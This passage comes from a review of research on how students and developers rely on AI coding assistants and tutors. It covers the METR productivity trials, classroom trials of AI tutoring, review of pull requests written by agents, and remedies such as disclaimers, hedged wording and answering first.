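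The study included only 21 students from one class, so it can't show how common these patterns are. It also can't show whether accepting more suggestions caused students to struggle or the reverse. The tools have changed a great deal since the study, and many now write whole programs and run the tests.

### Trust after a lecture and a ten-day project

Larger programs give students more chances to see where an AI tool fails. At the University of California San Diego, Shah and colleagues surveyed 71 advanced students before and after a lecture on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project. Half of the students had never used Copilot before. The lecturer explained roughly how language models work and showed Copilot giving both good and bad answers. For the project, students used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

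The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what it will do next because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
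| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but the rise in overall trust was not statistically significant at either stage. Students' confidence that they could predict Copilot's behaviour changed most clearly, rising by a full point after the lecture. The survey didn't test whether their predictions became more accurate.

Students' trust also changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Asked directly, 49% of students said their trust had risen during the lecture, and 17% said it had fallen. For the project, the figures were 39% and 37%. Most of those whose trust rose during the project mentioned correct code, and most of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Overall, 37% of students said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work. One student reported repeatedly asking it for the file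 that controlled a menu, then having to find the file without its help.

This could be calibration, with students adjusting their trust to what they had seen. But Shah and colleagues didn't measure how often Copilot was right for each student or which of its suggestions students accepted. A student who happened to ask easier questions might end up trusting Copilot more than is warranted.

### Experienced developers misjudged their own speed

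Professional developers can judge code much better than students can, but they may still misjudge how much an AI helps them. In research that Shah and colleagues cite, early-career developers accepted more of an AI's suggestions than senior ones did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that tested whether experienced developers could tell how AI tools affected their speed.

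For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

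| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

By these figures, developers expected a task that would take an hour without AI to take 46 minutes with it, later thought it had taken 48, and actually needed 71. They were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. Experience may not have corrected their view of AI because they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI.

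The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's output, so the delay didn't come from accepting whatever it produced. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A developer who rejects bad code can therefore still rely on AI too much, by asking for help that takes longer to check and repair than the task itself would take. The usual measure of over-reliance doesn't count this extra time.

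A quick test would also have missed some of the AI's failures. Becker and colleagues describe early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. Developers said the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about their projects.

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew large, mature projects very well. METR (2026) reported a follow-up, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

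METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than this, but considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore probably missed many tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

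The follow-up data also suggest that developers have some sense of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Knowing which tasks suit AI can be useful even when developers misjudge how much time it will save.

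### Reviewing code that agents write

As agents write more code, developers have more to check. Teams usually check it through pull requests, proposed changes that someone can review before they are added to the shared program. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software-analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Teams that adopted AI may differ from other teams in other ways, so the figures don't show that AI caused all of this.

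Pull requests often receive little written discussion of their code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. The median pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether an agent or a person had written it. Reviewers may still have read the code. In another study that Farrag summarises, most rejected agent pull requests also had no such comments, so reviewers can reach a decision without leaving any.

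It is unclear whether reviewers look hardest at the most difficult changes, as they ideally would. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) built models using what a reviewer could see when a pull request opened, including the number of lines and files changed, the length of the description and the popularity of the project. The models predicted well whether the project would accept the change, but only modestly how many comments it would receive or how long acceptance would take.

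Review effort therefore doesn't simply follow the size of a change. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest it also depends on which reviewers are available and how each team works. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long change may be routine and need little discussion, while a short one can raise hard design questions. Time to acceptance also includes days a change spends waiting in a queue. Reviewers could therefore be giving difficult changes more attention even if these measures don't show it.

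Farrag's own study looked at reviewers' knowledge of the rest of the program, which can supplement tests. He analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects and found that 6.5% named an existing piece of the project outside the proposed change. The true share is probably higher, because his automatic method missed many such references. The odds of a comment containing one rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of a project's code files, which would turn a share of 6% into about 8%. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need for this knowledge isn't unique to agents' work.

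In one case, an agent updated the instructions for evaluating tables of data. A reviewer pointed out that people more often used a different function, which was already in a file the agent hadn't touched. Featuring the less common function in the instructions would not have made any test fail.

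## Can a learner rely too much on correct help?

A learner whose tutor never made mistakes would still have to decide how much help to use. Over-reliance would disappear, but excessive help use and the lost learning it causes (K in the rule for accepting, checking or working alone) would remain.

Psychologists distinguish performance (how well someone does during practice) from learning (a lasting change in what they can do). High marks on assisted work show only performance. To measure learning, a teacher has to take the help away and test the student later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this distinction classical and points out that data on how people use AI reveal much more about the skills they already have than about the ones they are forming.

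### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to practise maths with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or without AI. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a different topic with the whole class, then students practised and took a test on their own.

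The table compares both AI groups with the students who practised without AI, using figures from The Hechinger Report.

| | Practice problems solved | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Students often asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used it as a "crutch" and missed the practice they needed. But the chatbot's mistakes may have contributed. It answered only half of the problems correctly, using a wrong method 42% of the time and making arithmetic errors 8% of the time. Some students may therefore have learned a faulty method rather than missed practice with a sound one.

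The trial can't separate these explanations, because the hint-giving tutor withheld answers and also made far fewer errors than the chatbot, since it had the correct solutions. Students who used this tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the group without AI but did no better on the test.

Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those who used the chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the test than they had. Assisted practice can therefore distort a student's estimate of their own error rate, which they need when deciding whether to work alone.

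### When every answer is right

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. They gave the assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem, which largely ruled out the tutor's errors as an explanation for their results. Participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

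In the first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with the assistant available, and the other solved them without it. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the start, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows the results for the final three problems.

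| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with initial test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more of them, though the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance.

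The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the initial test, and the 6-point gap they found is the better estimate for fractions.

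How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

But participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant at all, solved 89%. They had practised in much the same way as the group without AI but did 12 points better, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated. The groups' scores on the initial test did not differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems.

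These experiments measured willingness to try as well as skill. In the reading experiment, skipping could account for up to 7 points of the 13-point gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Participants had little reason to resist that feeling, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. A student in an exam has much more reason to keep trying. The final problems also came immediately after participants lost access to the assistant, so the effect might fade within a day, or build up over months of use.

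In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. The second finding again comes from comparing people who chose to ask for help with people who chose not to.

### Which uses of AI preserved learning

The fraction experiments tested a skill that most participants already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code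 for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find errors.

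That gap connects excessive help use to over-reliance, because developers who let an assistant write correct code may later be less able to spot its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. The table uses the group sizes and scores published by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
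|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

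The 12 developers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three rows averaged 33%. Spending longer on the task was not enough to score well, since the slowest developers had the lowest scores. They asked the assistant many questions, but they were trying to get the code working rather than to understand it.

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked the assistant to fix errors may have been struggling already. The randomised comparison shows that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, but it doesn't show that developers who didn't ask for explanations would have scored higher if they had. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone remembered later.

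### A course assistant that few students used

In a semester-long trial in autumn 2025, University of Maryland researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites, and 2,379 students took part. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, drew on materials the instructor had chosen, and answered questions directly by default.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the AI tutor. Across all courses, the estimated difference was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison, and students were active on the course website on fewer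 days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

Those effects are very large for a tool that few students used. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen argues that such low use should have produced no measurable effect, and that the main claims are unsupported or wrong.

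A rough calculation supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, an average fall of 0.37 standard deviations implies a fall of about 2.5 among users, enough to take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class. For participation, the implied fall is 6 standard deviations, which is not credible. Use may have been higher in the sections behind these estimates, but it would have to be several times higher to make the figures plausible.

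The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if instructors changed their teaching once it was available. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers randomised instructors, not students. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers or a few who set many online quizzes could make a noticeable difference. Both groups could also use other AI tools, so the trial did not compare students who had AI with students who had none.

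Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said the university had no clear findings and was holding off on a wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The trial is a good reason to test such tools before adopting them, but it is weak evidence that correct help harms learning. It also didn't test structured tutoring, since only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer.

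### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other randomised trials found that students learned more with AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared a lesson from an AI tutor with a class built around active exercises in a Harvard physics course. Students who used the AI tutor averaged 4.4 on the test afterwards, and those in the class averaged 3.6, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* notes that the tutor was instructed to "never reveal the full solution", only the next step. Because the AI tutor replaced an entire lesson, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from withholding solutions.

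AI has also helped students without such restrictions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic and wrote an essay, with or without access to AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with a textbook alone or with a GPT-4 tutor as well. 190 Research Blog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that unrestricted access to the tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading.

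Results in schools have been more modest. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students practised maths on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. The tutor may have added little because students rarely used it.

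In Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that helps step by step. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also led this study.

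The Goblins study wasn't randomised, so it can't show that the tutor caused the difference. Students who practised more may have been more motivated and might have scored higher anyway. Even if practice did cause the gain, the same problems on paper might have worked as well. The study's stronger result is that half of the students used the tutor enough to reach two problems a week. Their teachers assigned the problems, whereas students in Maryland had to decide for themselves to open the assistant.

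### What separates the designs

Withholding answers doesn't by itself determine whether students learn. The Turkish tutor withheld them and produced no gain on the test, while students in the economics experiment learned more with no restriction. Withholding answers may also lead students to stop asking. According to a summary on the EdWorkingPapers website, students in the Tennessee trial largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers.

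At home, students can also use a chatbot that doesn't withhold answers. FutureEd describes a study of ALEKS, an online maths platform, that compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to enter into one. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on the word problems, and their results on the two kinds of problem began to diverge.

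Which work the AI takes over may matter more. In the fraction experiments, the assistant solved the same kind of problem that people later faced alone, so every copied answer removed a chance to practise for the test. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, AI took over part of the writing, but the test covered the topic, and students spent the time they saved learning about it. This would explain why similar access to AI helped in one case and hurt in the other, though no one has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, the same use of AI could harm a student whose course is meant to teach writing.

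Another difference is who starts the work. The seven developers who asked only about concepts wrote their own code and fixed their own errors, while the assistant in the fraction experiments would give the answer before the learner had tried anything. Edtech Insiders describes a study of two tools, a chatbot that gave answers and a reviewer that checked students' work without revealing the answer, so students had to produce something first. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on exams, and those who used the reviewer more did better. This is only a correlation, and stronger students may have had more work ready to review.

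Students left to themselves seldom ask for feedback on their own work. In the Maryland trial, 0.7% of requests to the assistant were for such feedback, while 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions.

The designs also differ in how much students practise after getting help, and in what they practise. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning Python. All had the same tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose to suit each student's progress. The second group did better on the final exam. Since the tutor was the same, the gain must have come from what students practised rather than from the tutor's explanations.

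*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on another middle-school maths platform that tested an AI tutor with and without mastery practice. Mastery practice led more students to get three answers right in a row, but on its own it did not improve scores on a later test. Combining it with the tutor gave the most encouraging results, though the gains were only marginally significant and came mainly from material that students had already practised.

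## What helps learners tell correct answers from wrong ones?

To help students spot a tutor's wrong answers, researchers have tried warnings, hedged wording, shorter answers and practice at finding errors. Withholding solutions or assigning more practice may protect learning, but neither shows students which answers are wrong. A good remedy improves discrimination, meaning that learners reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A remedy that only makes learners accept fewer answers overall also lowers over-reliance, but it doesn't improve discrimination.

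Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a student accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After a warning, the student accepts 70% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance has fallen by 29 percentage points, which would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the student now rejects 16 more right answers and only about 6 more wrong ones. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well the student tells right answers from wrong ones, hardly changes, going from 0.76 to 0.75.

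A cue directly helps learners tell wrong answers from right ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. If it appears on a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by w/r. With a warning under every answer, w and r are both 100%, so the odds don't change. Such a warning can help only indirectly, by getting the learner to check.

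### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a warning in a Canadian university databases course in spring 2024. The 199 participants first answered a difficult question alone, choosing any number of five options, then revised their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to verify the information.

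The researchers had not planted any errors, but the tutor handled this question badly. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted the tutor, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average number of changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 |
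| Students who changed nothing | 42% | 36% |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, but the evidence is weak. Only the difference in message length was statistically significant. The difference in scores narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and the difference in the number of changes was further from it (p = 0.19).

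We also can't tell from the experiment how the disclaimer affected students' use of correct advice, because the researchers compared scores without separating good advice from bad. On a question where the tutor did more harm than good, students who doubted everything it wrote would also have lost fewer marks. Students with the disclaimer made only 17% fewer changes but lost 64% fewer marks, so they may have chosen their changes more carefully, but the figures are too imprecise to tell.

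The same experiment tested whether it helps to describe the tutor to students. Before using it, some students saw its full instructions, some saw a summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Neither description measurably changed scores. Students who saw the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who read the unrelated text, and were more likely to rephrase the question instead of pasting it in. But the descriptions also raised expectations. Students who saw either one lowered their rating of the tutor's helpfulness by 1.28 points after using it, compared with 0.83 for the others. Many students wanted to know how often the tutor was right, but the descriptions only covered its purpose.

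*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports a better test of a disclaimer, because it measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. The researchers gave 400 people recruited online two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer with every piece of advice, and two other groups saw different remedies.

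On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone. Of the three remedies, only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. That ratio can rise just because people become stricter about accepting advice. For the student in the example above, it goes from 1.3 to 1.7 with almost no change in the ability to tell right advice from wrong. But strictness alone wouldn't lead people to follow more of the right advice, so the disclaimer seems to have helped them tell the two apart.

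The disclaimer helped on the logic questions but not on the jars, perhaps because a disclaimer works only where people can check the advice. Someone who rereads a logic question may find the flaw in the advice, but nobody can count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also used only two logic questions, so the benefit may not extend to others. The effect may also fade, since people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

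A warning can also affect how much help students ask for. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them error-free hints and feedback that the researchers had written in advance. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The message to the other group only asked them to read Maddox's guidance carefully.

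The students who read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so the study has no results on learning.

It seems odd that students asked for more hints after being warned that hints could be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted further hints to clarify the ones they doubted, or may have become less sure of themselves. They acknowledge that more requests don't necessarily mean more reflection. If the extra hints replaced students' own effort, a warning meant to make them more careful would have led them to overuse help. The experiment couldn't test whether students could tell correct hints from wrong ones, because none of the hints were wrong.

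### Expressions of uncertainty

A tutor can also express uncertainty in its answers. In a 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that did so in every response. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Like a constant warning, uncertainty that never varies doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. A learner who rejects an answer also still has to find the right one. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible, and that learners need support to keep working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

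A tutor's hedging can be much more useful when it varies from answer to answer. Suppose a tutor is wrong 20% of the time and hedges on 70% of its wrong answers but only 14% of its right ones. Then 56% of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with 8% of the others, so the student knows to check the hedged ones first.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers set two thresholds for the model's internal confidence. Answers below the lower threshold should come with "not sure", those between the two with "somewhat sure", and those above the upper one with "sure". Because the researchers matched wording to confidence only after the experiment, no participant used a model whose wording was consistently informative. People who did might learn to pay more attention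 to its hedges, so the benefit could be larger in real use.

But a tutor's ordinary wording may not follow any such rule. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, examined how five commercial models expressed uncertainty and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The link between words such as "certainly" and "might" and the correctness of an answer ranged from perfect to reversed, so hedged answers were sometimes more likely to be right. The models' use of such words also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, so a student who learns what a tutor's hedges mean in history may be misled by them in chemistry.

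Even an honest hedge can be hard to interpret. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. People also hedge to be polite, so a student may mistake real doubt for politeness. Percentages avoid some of this vagueness but can imply more precision than the model has.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a second remedy, which showed varying uncertainty by highlighting doubtful words. Words appeared in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting resisted more of the wrong advice. They also followed less of the right advice, although that drop was not statistically significant. In the jar task, they were less willing to adopt good advice in full. Overall, the highlighting did not significantly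 improve appropriate reliance.

A word's low probability may be a poor cue to errors, because it can mean either that the model was unsure of a fact or that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Highlighting may work better with a different measure of the model's uncertainty. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface for checking AI answers about research articles against their sources, cites a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors.

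### Shorter answers, explanations and sources

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners got better at detecting logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other resources more often. A bad inference may be easier to spot with less text around it, but shortening an answer doesn't make a false definition easier to recognise, because the learner still has nothing to compare it with. This may be why Steyvers and colleagues found that cutting explanations to a single sentence reduced people's confidence without clearly improving their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

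*PaperTrail* summarises a study in which explanations tended to increase people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Such explanations are no more help in telling the two apart than a constant warning, which reduces reliance on both.

The experiment with tutors who judged examples of praise is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that people rejected fewer of GPT-4's correct verdicts when it also highlighted the relevant words and explained its reasoning in writing. The share rejected fell from 21% to 16% among trained tutors and from 13% to 8% among online participants. The researchers credit the written reasoning, because highlighting alone had no notable effect overall. But people who accept more verdicts, whether correct or wrong, will also reject fewer correct ones, so the lower figures alone don't show that people got better at telling the two apart.

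The evidence for providing sources is stronger. In the same study that *PaperTrail* summarises, sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong and supported appropriate reliance when it was right. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer and may contain the same mistake, whereas a textbook page is independent of the model. The benefit depends on the learner opening the source and understanding it, which is harder for a beginner.

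Students in the databases course asked for citations to the textbook or to particular course material. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", and others were willing to trust the tutor because the instructor had approved it. Bo and colleagues warn that students who leave verification to the instructor may do less of it themselves. The instructor's approval also applies equally to every answer the tutor gives, so it doesn't help students tell which answers are correct.

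### Answering first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, a system might delay its answer, show it only on request, or require people to commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such functions can reduce over-reliance.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why people might need forcing. They treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. On this account, people who accept an answer without reading the explanation may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that reading it wasn't worth the effort. Remedies should therefore make checking easier (a smaller c in the rule for when to check) or make mistakes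 matter more (a larger L). Forcing instead makes people do part of the work whether or not they think it is worthwhile.

Answering before seeing the tutor's answer is more useful to learners who are usually right. Suppose the tutor is wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the student's. A student who is wrong 25% of the time will disagree with a quarter of the tutor's right answers and at least three-quarters of its wrong ones. When the two disagree, the chance that the tutor is wrong rises from 10% to between 25% and 31%, depending on how often the student and tutor make the same mistake. For a student who is wrong 60% of the time, that chance is only 7% to 16%. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning for the stronger student but almost useless to the weaker one, who needs a warning more.

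Having people answer first doesn't eliminate the problem. Everyone in the databases course answered first, and their scores still fell after they used the tutor. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where everyone also answered first, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with the advice, but they could have reached 62% by always choosing the better of the two answers. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice straight away, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

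The third remedy in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* left the conclusion out of the advice. On the logic questions, the model argued for an option without naming it. On the jars, it gave the steps of the calculation but not the final number. People who received this advice were better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer.

They also relied less on good advice about the jars, at least when the researchers counted any movement towards it as reliance. On the logic questions, the drop in following correct advice was not statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each group and two questions each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. The obstacle therefore made people rely less on advice, but it didn't clearly make them better at telling good advice from bad.

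There is evidence that attempting a problem before seeing the AI's answer helps students learn, but less evidence that it helps them detect errors. Bo and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations from GPT-4 improved learning, especially when students had attempted the problems first. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* describes CodeTailor, a tool that turns a student's incorrect program into a personalised puzzle. Students who used it stayed more engaged than those who only saw a generated solution. Neither result shows whether students would notice a wrong explanation or solution.

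### Practising on planted errors

Students could also practise finding errors under a teacher's guidance. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which studying and correcting wrong solutions led to deeper understanding than studying only right ones, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But students who know a solution is wrong have an easier task than students using an AI tutor, who must first decide whether there is anything to correct.

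*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 115 children, from second-graders to high-school students, built their own chatbots. The children wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules and set how confident it should sound. While they tested their chatbots, the platform sometimes replaced a normal reply with a planted one that was fluent but wrong, without any sign of the change. The children could ask a second model to check a reply or compare two models' answers side by side.

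After the workshop, the middle- and high-school students gave higher ratings than before to their understanding of AI, their awareness of its false statements and their ability to build a trustworthy chatbot. The students were judging their own progress, and there was no comparison group. The researchers didn't report what share of the planted errors students caught, so the study doesn't measure how well students could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

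The platform may also have misled students into thinking that clear instructions prevent errors. It planted errors only when a chatbot's instructions were unclear, incoherent or not specific enough, and stopped once they improved. One student added a rule telling the chatbot to always double-check its information and said that this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked partly because it made the instructions specific enough for the platform to stop planting errors. An ordinary AI tutor can misread a chart even when the student's question is clear.

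Knowing that AI makes mistakes also didn't lead all the children to value accuracy or caution. On a confidence setting from 1 to 3, elementary students chose 2.7 on average, middle-school students 2.6, and high-school students, who preferred chatbots that were more open about their limits, 2.3. The age groups attended different programmes, so these differences may not be due to age. Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called both of their chatbots trustworthy, including one designed to be wrong, because they did what they were supposed to do. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them verify its answers.

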